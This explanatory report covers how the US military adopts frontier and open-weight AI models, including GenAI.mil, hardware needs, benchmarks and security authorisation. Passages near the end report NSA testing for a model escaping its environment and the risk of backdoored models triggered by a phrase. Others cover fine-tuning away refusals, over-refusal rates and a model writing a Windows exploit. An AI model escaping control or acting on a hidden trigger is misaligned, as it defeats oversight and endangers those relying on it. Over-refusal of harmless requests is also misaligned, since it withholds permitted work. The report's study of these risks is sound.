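Network defence is the most convincing reason to supply the strongest models, because attackers will use whatever models they can get. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit for a disclosed flaw in the core of Windows. Defenders who take weeks to install a patch would be exposed for most of that time to anyone with a similar model. In June, the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that frontier models could change cyber threats within months.

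Defenders can use such a model to find flaws in their own systems, as the NSA's experience shows. Senator Mark Warner, citing the NSA's director, said at a hearing on 11 June that Mythos had broken into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours. A US official later said Warner had misunderstood an authorised test of internal networks, Defense One reported. Even by the official's account, the model found vulnerabilities in classified systems (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*). An article in Small Wars Journal (2026) describes how an enemy could exploit such flaws in a war with China. Supply systems would keep running on corrupted data and send fuel to the wrong place, and commanders would hesitate because they no longer trusted their communications.

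Hegseth and Trump make a much broader argument based on "overmatch", a lead so large that an adversary can't compete and should be deterred from starting a war. Hegseth wrote in his January memo that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment", or of models not behaving as intended. Neither he nor Trump offers evidence that a model a few months newer would change the outcome of a battle. Most of the known work on GenAI.mil is administrative, and an older model could probably do much of it. Michael's example was a report to Congress that now takes five hours of staff time instead of 200.

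An advantage of older models is that people know more about how they fail. After six months of public use, many of a model's typical mistakes are widely known, and the military has had time to try it on its own tasks. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* argues that defence needs thorough benchmarking even more than business does, because the risks are higher and the requirements unusual. Thirty days from public release leaves little time for such benchmarking. Senator Elizabeth Warren wants hearings on whether the rush to adopt frontier models leaves Americans exposed, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*.

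At least for chat, cost is a weaker reason than it seems to use a less capable model. Fable 5.1 costs $10 per million tokens (words or fragments of words) of input and $50 per million of output. GenAI.mil users had sent about 77 million prompts by June 2026. If each had used 2,000 tokens of input and 500 of output, they would have cost about $3.5 million at those prices for half a year. Agents use far more tokens, since they may call a model hundreds of times for one task, and on a classified network chips are scarce whatever the price per token. Michael said that Maven users found Grok "way faster" than Claude and ChatGPT, and speed may matter more than the quality of the answer when time is short.

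A more powerful model can also do more damage if misused. Unauthorised users reached Mythos through a contractor within weeks of its announcement, according to OECD's *Unauthorized Access and Security Concerns Over Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026). Restricted access was Anthropic's main protection against misuse, and each additional agency or contractor with an account gives unauthorised users another way in. GenAI.mil had 1.7 million users by the end of August, according to Fortune (2026). The risk of unauthorised access is a strong reason not to offer all of them a model like Mythos, but a much weaker reason to withhold it from a small red team whose job is to find flaws before attackers do.

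## When do militaries use open-weight models?

Open-weight models suit a military that needs AI where there is no network access, wants to modify the model, or wants to keep using it regardless of what the developer later decides. They are usually less capable than closed models and require more work from the military's own staff. American companies have offered open-weight models to the Defense Department since 2024, but there is much more public information about these offers than about how military units use the models.

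### Reasons to hold the weights

*EdgeRunner 20B* (FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues, 2025) argues for running models on edge devices such as laptops and vehicle computers, partly because an enemy can destroy a data centre or cut the connection to it during a war. It adds that security rules keep classified data off public networks even in peacetime. The researchers work for EdgeRunner AI, which sells models of this kind.

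A small enough closed model could also run on a laptop if its developer agreed. But OpenAI's agreement with the department rules out edge devices, and a developer that allows its weights to be carried in vehicles risks an enemy capturing them. The developer of an open-weight model has already published its weights, so it has no such reason to object.

Holding a model's weights also protects a military if the supplier changes its mind. When the department announced its classified-network agreements in May 2026, Emil Michael, the under secretary, told CNBC that it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner", as Breaking Defense reported. He was alluding to Anthropic. He said the department had therefore signed up open-source developers as well as closed ones, and called the open-source part "a new effort". It was new at most as a department-wide policy, since the Army's TRACLM project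 had trained a language model on unclassified military documents by 2024.

Misha Laskin, who runs the start-up Reflection AI, goes further, saying in Constantin (2026), *Reflection’s first open-weight model, Beam, aims at China’s GLM-5.2*, that "the only way to own intelligence is, by definition, if it's open." That isn't strictly true, because a government could pay a closed developer for a permanent copy of its model, but no developer is publicly known to have sold one on those terms.

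Another reason to use open-weight models is the freedom to fine-tune them. Some developers of closed models let customers fine-tune a model through the developer's own service, but customers then have to send their training data to that service. A military that holds the weights can train the model on its own computers and choose which behaviour to change, including refusals.

Privacy is a reason to choose an open-weight model mainly when the alternative is a hosted service, because a closed model on government-run servers also keeps prompts private.

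### The American supply

Meta's acceptable use policy for Llama originally prohibited military uses, warfare and espionage. On 4 November 2024, Meta made an exception for US national security agencies and their contractors, days after Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's military had adapted an older Llama model. The same day, Scale AI, which prepares training data and sells software to the government, announced Defense Llama. Scale had fine-tuned Llama 3 on military doctrine, the law of armed conflict and Defense Department policy, and offered the model through Donovan, its platform for government users.

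OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2, on 5 August 2025 (Goldman, 2025, *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*). It comes in two sizes, with roughly 120 billion and 20 billion parameters. OpenAI keeps its closed models off edge devices but can't do the same with gpt-oss, and EdgeRunner AI has built a military model for laptops from the smaller version.

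According to TechSpot, the chipmaker NVIDIA is one of the eight companies in the May 2026 agreements, and its part centres on Nemotron, a family of open models designed for agents. NVIDIA also supplies Nemotron through Palantir for air-gapped networks, which have no connection to the internet or to less secure networks. NVIDIA's *Open Models, Closed Environments* says agencies can train these models on their own data and keep "full ownership of the resulting models", including the weights. Its examples are civilian, such as food safety and highways, so they are not evidence of military use.

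An agency that gets Nemotron this way depends less on a model developer but still depends on Palantir, whose software controls which data the model may use. NVIDIA and Palantir both have a commercial interest in the arrangement. NVIDIA sells the chips, and Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, has complained on television that closed frontier models cost too much and leave intellectual property unclear (Axios, *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model*, 2026).

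Reflection had not released any model when it joined the agreements that the department announced on 1 May 2026, so Senator Warren questioned its selection. The company unveiled its first model, Beam, on 5 October and published the weights on 16 October. The release also included smaller versions for cheaper hardware, code for fine-tuning, and tools that measure how a customer's changes affect Beam's abilities and safety guardrails (Deutscher, 2026, *Reflection AI open-sources Beam’s weights, post-training recipes*).

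A military customer might well use those tools. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that Beam refused or steered away from 88.9% of harmful requests but complied with only 81.5% of harmless ones. Test writers often make harmless requests resemble harmful ones, so Beam probably complies with harmless requests more often in office work. Questions about weapons and tactics, however, do resemble harmful requests.

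Reflection already had deals with several US government agencies when it unveiled Beam, according to *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam* (Forlini, 2026). No public account yet shows Beam running on a classified military network.

The War Department said it wanted to prevent "AI vendor lock", but some of the eight suppliers have financial ties to each other. NVIDIA has invested in Reflection. Reflection also rents computing from SpaceX for roughly $150 million a month, under a lease that either side can end with 90 days' notice, according to the forecasting company FutureSearch. If SpaceX ended the lease, the department could keep using Beam, but it might wait much longer for the next version.

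The licences differ mostly in how they treat military use in general. None of them now prevents the US military from using these models.

| Model | Licence | Terms that bear on military use |
|---|---|---|
| Llama (Meta) | Meta's own licence and acceptable use policy | General ban, with Meta's exception for US national security agencies and their contractors, later widened to some allies |
| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | Apache 2.0, with a short usage policy | No ban; users must obey the law |
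| Nemotron (NVIDIA) | Varies by model, mostly NVIDIA's own licences | No general ban; versions built from Llama also carry Meta's terms |
| Beam (Reflection) | Apache 2.0 | No ban |

Apache 2.0 is a standard software licence that allows use for any purpose. A developer cannot revoke the licence for a version already released, but it can attach stricter terms to the next one. Military users of Llama rely on an exception to a ban, so they have to check that it covers each new model and each contractor.

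### How much hardware a model needs

Whether a military can use an open-weight model in a particular place depends first on memory. The computer has to hold all the weights, and the space they take up is easy to calculate:

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Developers commonly publish weights at 16 bits each. Quantisation rounds them to 8 or 4 bits, which saves memory at some cost in quality. A model with 120 billion parameters needs 120 × 16 ÷ 8 = 240 gigabytes (GB) at 16 bits and 120 × 4 ÷ 8 = 60 GB at 4 bits. The same sum for other sizes gives:

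| Model | Parameters | At 16 bits | At 8 bits | At 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20-billion model, such as the smaller gpt-oss | 20 billion | 40 GB | 20 GB | 10 GB |
| 120-billion model, such as the larger gpt-oss | 120 billion | 240 GB | 120 GB | 60 GB |
| Beam | 501.3 billion | 1,003 GB | 501 GB | 251 GB |
| Amazon Ergo, released 1 December 2026 | 1.1 trillion | 2,200 GB | 1,100 GB | 550 GB |

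Actual 4-bit files are somewhat larger because the format also stores scaling factors and developers often keep the parts of the model that are sensitive to rounding at higher precision.

The computer also needs memory for each conversation. The model stores intermediate results for every token so that it doesn't have to process the whole text again before writing the next token. The larger gpt-oss has 36 layers, and half of them use the entire conversation. Each of those 18 layers stores 1,024 two-byte numbers per token, so together they take about 37 kilobytes per token. A prompt of 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a long book, therefore takes 3.7 GB. Ten analysts with prompts of that length need 37 GB, which raises the total at 4 bits from 60 to 97 GB.

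This is a modest amount of memory for a data centre. NVIDIA's H100, a common server chip, has 80 GB. One chip holds the 4-bit model and four or five of those long conversations, and two chips serve all ten analysts. At 16 bits, the weights alone would fill three chips, so the operator would need a fourth for the conversations. Before any prompts, Beam takes four chips at 4 bits and thirteen at 16 bits, which is more than the eight in a standard server.

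Beam is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only 23.4 billion of its 501.3 billion parameters for each token. This reduces the computing it needs but not the memory. The next token may use a different set of parameters, so all of them have to be in memory.

A vehicle has less space, power and cooling. A powerful desktop graphics card such as NVIDIA's RTX 5090 has 32 GB of memory, which is plenty for a 20-billion-parameter model at 4 bits but too little for a 120-billion-parameter one. The larger model would fit on a robotics module such as NVIDIA's Jetson Thor, which has 128 GB, but it would run more slowly than on a server chip. Beam would not fit on either and would need something closer to a small server rack, perhaps at a command post.

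Small models are fast enough on ordinary machines. FitzGerald and colleagues measured the smaller gpt-oss at 262 tokens per second on an RTX 5090, 95 on a MacBook Pro and 23 on a MacBook Air, compared with 155 for GPT-5 through OpenAI's service. A sealed computer in a hot vehicle might be slower than these consumer machines.

The same researchers estimated the yearly cost of one GPT-5 user at the prices of the time. Asking 25 questions per working day would cost $249, running 25 longer agent tasks a day would cost $6,273, and checking incoming data every minute would cost $14,454. They assumed that a local model costs nothing more once the military has bought the hardware, which leaves out electricity, repairs and staff. Local hardware would be hard to justify on cost alone for occasional questions, but it makes more sense for a monitor that runs all day.

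### How far open models trail closed ones

On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best public closed model, and the best American open-weight model was about six months behind. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculates these gaps by taking each open model's score on an index that combines several tests and finding when a public closed model first reached that score.

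| Ability and source | Date | Open-weight model | Country | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General, Raschka | 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | China | 93 days |
| General, Raschka | 3 December 2026 | Amazon Ergo | US | 177 days |
| General, Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | Average for the leading open models | Any | 4 months |
| Cybersecurity, Epoch AI | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | China | 6 to 7 months |
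| Cybersecurity, AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | China | 4 to 7 months |

Epoch AI, a research group, uses its own index for general ability, so its four-month average isn't exactly comparable with Raschka's figures. The gap seems to be wider in cybersecurity. In Epoch's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found that the leading open model was Chinese, so a buyer limited to American models was at least 6 to 7 months behind in October. The UK's AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* had found a smaller gap in July, after a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

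The lag also depends on the day it is measured. Kimi was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and fell further behind every day afterwards because no better open model appeared. Ergo was 175 days behind on its first day. All the comparisons are with public models, and Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

By this measure, choosing an American developer therefore sets the US military back about three months, and choosing Reflection could set it back further. Reflection says its Beam model is competitive with larger models such as GLM-5.2, but FutureSearch found that Beam ranked eleventh of the twelve open-weight models on a widely used index. Companies tend to report tests that suit their models. The index may still undervalue Beam for some work, because Reflection built it mainly for coding, reasoning and agents,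 but a customer choosing on general ability would have had better options.

Militaries also wait for closed models. ChatGPT Mil launched with a model that had probably been public for more than 120 days. If a military could install Ergo on the day of its release, it would be less than two months worse off than ChatGPT Mil's users were at launch. Same-day installation is an optimistic assumption because open models also need security approval.

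These figures don't apply to a vehicle crew, which would have to use a much smaller model because Ergo needs 550 GB even at 4 bits. The case for open weights at the edge therefore depends on whether a small model can do a limited set of military tasks well enough.

### A test of a small military model

FitzGerald and colleagues tested this with EdgeRunner 20B, a version of the smaller gpt-oss that they had trained on 1.6 million pairs of military questions and answers. Language models wrote the pairs from military documents and websites. One model summarised each document, another wrote questions and answers from it, and a third corrected or discarded the poor ones.

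The researchers then tested EdgeRunner 20B and GPT-5, which was among the strongest closed models when they published in October 2025, on questions from four test sets. Another language model graded the written answers. The table shows results with both models set to medium reasoning, a setting that controls how long a model works on a problem before answering. A plus sign means EdgeRunner 20B made more errors than GPT-5.

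| Test set | Questions | How the researchers made it | Errors relative to GPT-5 | Statistically clear difference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combat arms, mainly infantry | 180 | With AI help, checked by Army officers | −26.7% | No |
| Combat medic | 446 | With AI help, checked by Army officers | +32.0% | No |
| Cyber operations | 142 | By a former Army cyber expert, without AI | +39.3% | No |
| General military knowledge | 5,000 | With AI help, checked by Army officers | −5.4% | Yes, in favour of EdgeRunner 20B |

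EdgeRunner 20B clearly won three of the twelve comparisons across the low, medium and high reasoning settings, GPT-5 clearly won two, and the other seven had no clear winner. The researchers call this parity. The result is good for a model small enough to run on a laptop, but it is weaker evidence of equal ability than "parity" implies.

A difference that is not statistically clear may still be large, especially with so few questions. On the cyber set, the standard error was 56 percentage points, so EdgeRunner 20B's true error count could be anywhere from somewhat lower than GPT-5's to more than twice as high. The combat medic set is more worrying because EdgeRunner 20B made about 69% more errors than GPT-5 at the high setting, a statistically clear difference.

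FitzGerald and colleagues also withhold the absolute scores and the questions on national security grounds, though they let US military members and civil servants request an audit. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether 32% more errors means a rise from three wrong answers in a hundred to four, which a medic could perhaps tolerate, or from thirty to forty, which would perhaps be too many.

All of EdgeRunner 20B's clear wins came on tests that the researchers built with much the same software that produced its training data. They removed questions that closely matched the training pairs, but the tests may still favour a model that has learned the style of such questions. The cyber set is the only one a person wrote from scratch. On it, EdgeRunner 20B made more errors than GPT-5 at two of the three settings, although none of the differences was clear. The main results don't include the original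 gpt-oss's scores on the military questions, so they don't show how much fine-tuning helped.

All four sets consist of questions whose correct answers are in official sources. The researchers suggest that the model can also match a cloud model at combining military plans, but such questions are a poor test of that. The results support a more limited use, as a reference assistant for troops without a connection. Retrieval-augmented generation from the relevant manuals might work about as well for that purpose without fine-tuning.

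Fine-tuning can also go badly wrong. The team did more than 40 full training runs. In two otherwise similar runs, making each adjustment to the weights ten times larger produced about 4.6 times as many errors on the combat arms test. A military that wants to tune its own models needs a good test set and people who can spot such problems.

EdgeRunner 20B still refused requests after it was trained on military subjects. In their later study of refusals, FitzGerald and colleagues raised a tuned model's answer rate by 66.5 percentage points, while its performance on other military tasks fell by an average of 2% in relative terms.

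### Running, securing and trusting the model

A military that downloads a model has to do work that the developer would do for a hosted one. It has to buy the chips, set up the software that runs the model and add its own safeguards. It also has to test each new version and decide when to switch. A contractor can do most of this, but the military then depends on the contractor.

Fine-tuned weights need more protection than the public ones. An enemy who captures a vehicle carrying an ordinary copy of gpt-oss gains nothing from the model, since anyone can download it. A copy that the military has trained on secret documents could reveal some of their contents. NVIDIA advertises that an agency's tuned weights "encode their operational knowledge", which is also a reason to protect them. A military can reduce the risk by training edge models only on unclassified manuals and keeping secret files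 in a separate, encrypted library.

The risk from a model's origin is harder to deal with. Nobody can read the billions of numbers that make up the weights to find out whether the developer, or someone who tampered with the training data, taught the model to behave differently when it sees a certain phrase. NVIDIA says independent researchers can find flaws and unintended behaviour in an open model, and they can test it as much as they like, but testing would find this kind of behaviour only if a tester happened to trigger it.

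Knowing exactly what went into the model would help, but few developers publish that. In *Open Language Models* (2026), Lambert distinguishes open-weight models from open-source ones, whose developers also release the training data and code. He places Nemotron between the two because NVIDIA publishes much but not all of its training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the full account of training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

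Buyers therefore tend to judge a model by who made it. *Reflection AI unveils an open-source Western answer to Chinese labs* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) describes Beam as an option for Western governments that won't or can't use Chinese models. Avoiding Chinese models is a sensible precaution for a military, because the Chinese government might press a developer to plant hidden behaviour. Choosing an American model removes that worry, but someone other than the developer can still plant material in its training data.

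## How is a model installed on a military network?

Getting any model into use on a US military network can take months or years, even though downloading an open-weight model may take only an afternoon. The office responsible has to choose a network, find approved computers, document and test the security of the whole system, and persuade an official to accept the remaining risk. Engineers then connect the model to user accounts and data. ChatGPT went through this procedure in 2026 and reached defence staff on GenAI.mil 203 days after OpenAI announced the deployment.

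### Choosing a network and a place to run the model

The choice of network depends on the most sensitive data that people will enter. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs the department's networks, defines the Impact Levels in its public cloud security guide. Besides IL5 and IL6, the guide has IL2 for public information and other data that needs little protection, and IL4 for controlled unclassified information. IL5 covers controlled information that needs stronger protection than IL4 gives, and unclassified systems that matter to national security. The guide has no IL7, which may be why press reports define that level so vaguely.

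The office also has to decide where the chips will be. Unclassified work usually runs in a government cloud, which a company such as Google, Amazon or Microsoft keeps separate from its ordinary commercial service. Some serious planning can be done there. Nine writers at the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used GenAI.mil to produce a complete exercise order in six weeks, a job that normally takes a much larger staff six to nine months, according to department testimony cited by Military Times.

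Secret and top secret work needs separate computers. Emil Michael, the under secretary, said in June that this work requires an air-gapped cloud that is "bespoke, and it's only usable by us" (DefenseScoop, *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says*, 2026). Amazon and Microsoft run cloud regions (groups of data centres) for classified data.

A military can also install an isolated system on its own premises. With Google Distributed Cloud, for example, the customer gets servers and software that can run Gemini without any connection to Google or the internet. A classified cloud region is also cut off from the internet, but a cloud company runs it and several agencies can share its chips.

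| Setting | What it permits | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Unclassified government cloud | Work up to IL5; a large pool of chips; quick updates; web search | Any classified work; use without a network connection |
| Classified cloud region | Secret or top secret work; chips shared between agencies; support from the provider's cleared staff | Internet access; borrowing chips from the commercial cloud; help from engineers without clearances |
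| Air-gapped installation on the customer's premises | Work at whatever level the site is approved for; use when outside links fail | Expansion beyond the chips on site; automatic updates |
| Edge deployment | Use in a vehicle, ship or field post with no connection at all | Large models on small equipment; central monitoring while disconnected |

Cameron Stanley, who heads the office that runs GenAI.mil, wrote to a House subcommittee in May that his staff were already installing "edge nodes" with forward units, and that four more were due in US Central Command's region within weeks (Stanley, 2026, *Written Statement for the Record*). The nodes supply tactical data to Maven, Palantir's command-and-control platform. Stanley did not say whether any of the nodes run a language model.

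### Security controls and authorisation

Federal agencies have long assessed the security of their systems with the Risk Management Framework, a procedure written by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The system's owner rates how much harm a leak, corrupted data or an outage would do. This rating determines which safeguards, called controls, the system needs from a NIST catalogue of more than a thousand. For example, the system might have to lock an account after repeated failed logins and encrypt the data on its disks.

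The owner puts the controls in place and documents them, and an assessor checks whether they work. A senior official reads the results and decides whether to sign an authorisation to operate. The official can refuse, or sign on condition that the owner fixes certain weaknesses by a deadline. Once the system is authorised, the owner must keep monitoring it and report significant changes, which for an AI system would presumably include a new model.

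Running a model on an approved cloud reduces the work of getting it authorised. DISA gives a cloud service a provisional authorisation at a particular Impact Level, and every system built on the service inherits the controls that the provider already runs, such as guards, locks and network defences. The owner of a new AI application has to prove only the remaining controls, including how the application handles accounts and uploaded files.

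In September 2025 the department announced a successor to its version of the framework, with more automation and continuous monitoring. Stanley said the following June that authorisation could still take up to two years, so a model may be out of date before anyone can use it. Edwards (2026) reports in *Cameron Stanley* that the department is piloting AI agents to write the compliance documents, because staff otherwise type "massive pages of documents every time". A language model could probably save much of that typing, but it would not shorten the search for weaknesses, and assessors would have to watch for fluent descriptions of controls that don't match the real system.

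Other parts of the department can refuse a system that one official has approved. In April 2025 the Army blocked NIPRGPT, an Air Force chatbot for unclassified work, over concerns about "cybersecurity and data governance". About 700,000 people across the department had used it, according to *Despite Early Missteps, GenAI.mil Could Be a Force Multiplier*, an article from SOAA, a special operations veterans' group. The department retired NIPRGPT on 31 December, three weeks after GenAI.mil opened. All the services have since adopted GenAI.mil as their preferred system, which should make such conflicts less common.

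### Carrying the model onto an isolated network

On an unclassified cloud, engineers can copy a model's weights over an encrypted connection. An isolated network has no such connection, so a team has to bring in everything the model needs: the weights, the software that runs them, the drivers for the chips, and every library these programs depend on. If a library is missing, the installer can't download it from the internet, so somebody has to take it through the whole transfer process.

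The team scans the files for malicious code and calculates a checksum for each, a short string that changes if the contents do. Files in one older format for weights can contain hidden commands that run when a program opens them. Newer formats such as safetensors store only the numbers and a description of them. The team then moves the files to the military network on a disk or through a cross-domain solution, a guarded gateway between networks of different classification. The NSA sets the security requirements for these gateways, and some of them contain a data diode, hardware that lets data travel in only one direction. After the transfer, the team recalculates the checksums to confirm that the files arrived unchanged.

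Reflection's Beam takes up 1,003 gigabytes (8,024 gigabits) at 16 bits per parameter, so a one-gigabit-per-second link would copy it in a little over two hours. Scanning, review and approval are likely to take far longer, and the team has to repeat them for every new version.

Moving information out of a military network is harder than moving it in. An error report from a secret network may contain part of a secret prompt, so someone with a clearance has to review it before the developer's uncleared engineers can read it. A fault that the developer could fix in a day on its public service may therefore take much longer to diagnose.

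The developer of a closed model also has to let the weights leave its own data centres. Encryption protects them in transit and on disk. Once the model is running, a server administrator might be able to copy the weights from memory, unless the chips encrypt the memory too, as some recent NVIDIA chips can.

### Connecting people and data

Engineers next connect the model to the department's identity system. Staff log in to GenAI.mil with the Common Access Card, the department's smart card for troops, civilian employees and contractors. The AI system must also log who used it and when, so that security staff can investigate a leak. If the logs include prompts, they become another collection of sensitive text to protect.

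Access rules have to cover the data as well as the login, because retrieval-augmented generation should draw only on documents the user is cleared to see. Someone also has to make those documents searchable. According to German, the start-up Unstructured does this for government customers by converting unusual classified file formats into clean text and loading it into a database that software can search by meaning.

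GenAI.mil started with few such connections. In April, German reported, it could not search secure databases outside the portal, while products from Ask Sage, Palantir and Scale AI could. By May it offered file uploads, web search, research functions and saved chats, according to CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026). On 26 June the department moved GAMECHANGER, which searches defence policy documents, from its War Data Platform to GenAI.mil so that all employees could find it (Department of War, 2026).

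The last step is to give people and other software access to the model. People can use it through a chat window in a portal. Other software can call it through a programming interface, or API. For example, a maintenance system could have the model summarise every new fault report automatically. Staff can also use a model through an integrator's system such as Maven, which had more than 50,000 users by May, according to Stanley.

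GenAI.mil still had no API in September, according to an official Vincent quoted. Without one, users have to copy results from the chat window into their other systems by hand. This takes time, but it also limits the damage from a wrong answer or a hijacked prompt, because a person has a chance to notice the problem before the text goes anywhere else.

### ChatGPT on GenAI.mil

OpenAI announced on 9 February 2026 that it would put a custom version of ChatGPT on GenAI.mil, running in "authorized government cloud infrastructure". The Department of War announced the partnership the same day in *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership* but gave no time frame for the launch, as DefenseScoop pointed out. On 16 June, Mohammed Husain, who leads delivery of OpenAI's cyber products, told a conference that ChatGPT would go live "extremely soon" and that the company expected to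 make an announcement in early July, according to Nextgov's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in ‘early July’* (2026). ChatGPT went live at IL5 on 31 August, about eight weeks later than Husain had forecast.

The best public description of the security testing comes from a former defence official who took part in such tests and called the process "arduous". The official told Nextgov/FCW that a team must find computing capacity, track the users and their security conditions, compile the data the model will use, and anticipate what people will ask of it. As DISA builds this environment, the NSA looks for ways attackers could break in or the model could escape. The official did not define escape, but it presumably means that the model uses its tools to reach systems outside the environment.

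DISA could not approve the public service because controlled information "cannot be on a commercial model", according to a current official. Engineers instead built ChatGPT Mil to run separately from the public service. Neither DISA nor the NSA has published what it tested on ChatGPT Mil, how long the tests lasted or what the results were. Outsiders can therefore infer from the IL5 accreditation that officials accepted the security risk, but not how accurate the answers are.

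Neither OpenAI nor the department has publicly explained why the launch slipped from July to the end of August. Security testing is a plausible cause, since it went on for months. But Grok, an unrelated company's product that officials had promised for "early 2026", was also late and went live on the same day as ChatGPT. The delay may therefore have come from something the two products shared, such as the portal or a queue for testing. Officials may also have held one back to announce both at once.

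OpenAI's models themselves probably weren't the obstacle. According to Nextgov, federal staff could use GPT-5.4, a recent model, through Amazon's government cloud by early June, almost three months before ChatGPT Mil opened. Nextgov does not give that service's Impact Level, so it may have had to meet easier requirements than ChatGPT Mil.

### How many people use GenAI.mil

The department's figures for the portal rose quickly in 2026, but they don't all measure the same thing. The last figure in the table comes from Graham (2026), *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, and the one before it comes from Harper (2026), *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*.

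| Date in 2026 | Users | What the figure counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 February | Over 1 million | Everyone since the launch | Department of War |
| Late April | Over 1.3 million | Regular users | Nextgov |
| 14 May | Over 1.2 million | Not stated | Stanley |
| 12 June | 1.5 million | People using AI "every day" | DefenseScoop |
| Late June | Over 1.6 million | Everyone since the launch | Department of War |
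| 30 June | 1.7 million | Not stated | Edwards |
| 22 September | 1.7 million, of whom about 500,000 use it almost daily | Everyone since the launch | Harper |
| Reported 24 September | Over 2 million | Users in one week | Graham |

Michael's claim in June that 1.5 million people used AI every day is almost certainly wrong. Two weeks later, the department said just over 1.6 million people had ever tried the portal. CDO Magazine reported 57 million prompts by 22 May, which is too few for 1.5 million daily users. It works out to about 350,000 a day since the launch, or 44 per user in more than five months. Deputy under secretary James Mazol's estimate of 500,000 near-daily users is more believable.

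The last two rows also conflict, because two million people can't use a portal in one week if only 1.7 million have ever used it. Officials had been repeating the 1.7 million figure since June, so it was probably out of date by September. The higher figure might also be a count of visits rather than people, or include agents as well as people.

Michael and Mazol both say only about 80,000 people in the department used generative AI before the portal. Their figure exaggerates the growth in use if NIPRGPT alone had 700,000 users, although most of those users may have tried it only a few times.

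### The shortage of computing capacity

Officials describe computing capacity as the main limit on expansion. "We don't have the capacity," Stanley said in September, adding that the same was true across industry. He wants the department to match model size to the task, so that it doesn't use scarce chips to run a large model where a small one would do. Husain predicted that customers would focus more on "token efficiency", meaning the cost of each completed task.

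A short calculation gives an idea of how much hardware a chat service needs:

output tokens per second at the busiest time = daily users × requests per user × tokens per answer × share of the day's requests in the busiest hour ÷ 3,600

Mazol's 500,000 near-daily users are the only official figure in what follows. The rest are assumptions for illustration:

- Each person makes 10 requests a day, each with a prompt of about 1,500 words.
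- Each answer is about 375 words, or 500 tokens.
- A fifth of the day's requests come in the busiest hour.
- A server with eight chips produces 5,000 output tokens per second for all its users together, while also reading their prompts.
- Each server draws 14 kilowatts, including cooling.

The users then need 500,000 × 10 × 500 = 2.5 billion output tokens a day. Generating a fifth of that in one hour requires about 139,000 tokens per second, or 28 servers. The table also includes two heavier cases, in which each person also gives an agent one task a day that takes 100 model calls of 500 output tokens each.

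| Case | Output tokens per day | Servers | Chips | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 people, chat only | 2.5 billion | 28 | 224 | 0.4 megawatts |
| 500,000 people, chat and one agent task each | 27.5 billion | 306 | 2,448 | 4.3 megawatts |
| 3 million people, chat and one agent task each | 165 billion | 1,834 | 14,672 | 26 megawatts |

Actual throughput could easily be several times higher or lower, depending on the model and the chips. The chat-only case assumes 5 million requests a day, far more than the average of about 350,000 that GenAI.mil handled in its first months. Two servers would be enough for that average.

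Unclassified chat therefore can't explain the shortage. One agent task per person multiplies the hardware needed by eleven, and agents often read long documents at each step, which would raise it further. Classified networks add to the problem because they can't share chips. A server idle on the unclassified network at night can't run an analyst's work on SIPRNet, so each network needs enough hardware for its own busiest hour, plus spares.

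The department has asked for close to $30 billion in fiscal 2027 for AI Arsenal, a programme that would pay for supercomputers and the infrastructure to power them. Stanley's testimony describes three tiers.

| Tier | Size of each centre | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| National | 100 megawatts or more | Training the largest models on classified data |
| Regional | 10 megawatts or more | Serving commands and intelligence agencies; fine-tuning models on regional data |
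| Tactical | Up to 1 megawatt | Analysing drone footage, sensor data and intercepted signals close to the fighting, with or without a connection |

Even the heaviest case in the calculation would use only about a quarter of one national centre. At an assumed $300,000 each, the servers would cost $550 million, less than 2% of the request. Most of the money must therefore be for other things, such as training models, running simulations and analysing video, or for buildings and power stations. A member of Congress could reasonably accept that classified networks need more chips and still ask why they need this many.

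New infrastructure normally takes three to five years to build, according to Stanley, so the department plans to use industry's existing capacity while it builds its own centres on federal land. Michael worries that local opposition to data centres will slow construction. Location also affects safety. Early in the 2026 war with Iran, Iranian drones and missiles targeted commercial data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Stanley wants the tactical units to be easy to move and replace, which would help if an enemy attacked them.

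### Classified networks at the end of 2026

By the end of 2026, frontier models were running on classified US networks, though mostly inside integrators' systems, as far as the public record shows. Claude had been running on them through Palantir since 2024. Michael said that by 10 September about 90% of the department's classified work with Claude had moved to other companies' models, so at least some of those models had passed the necessary approvals. The Army's CamoGPT could also process secret data on SIPRNet, but had no web access.

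GenAI.mil took longer to reach these networks. According to the Department of War, the May agreements committed the suppliers to "provide resources to deploy their capabilities" at IL6 and IL7. Federal News Network reported that Andrew Mapes, the acting deputy head of the office that runs GenAI.mil, wanted the portal itself at both levels and expected additional models "within the next few months". The outlet said it was unclear when the models would be available on classified networks.

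Some later reports treated the agreements as if installation were already complete. Edwards, citing Defense One, wrote in July that the portal already hosted the companies' products at IL6 and IL7. But Stanley, who was in a better position to know, said in the same article that the department was still "looking at GenAI.mil going to higher classification levels".

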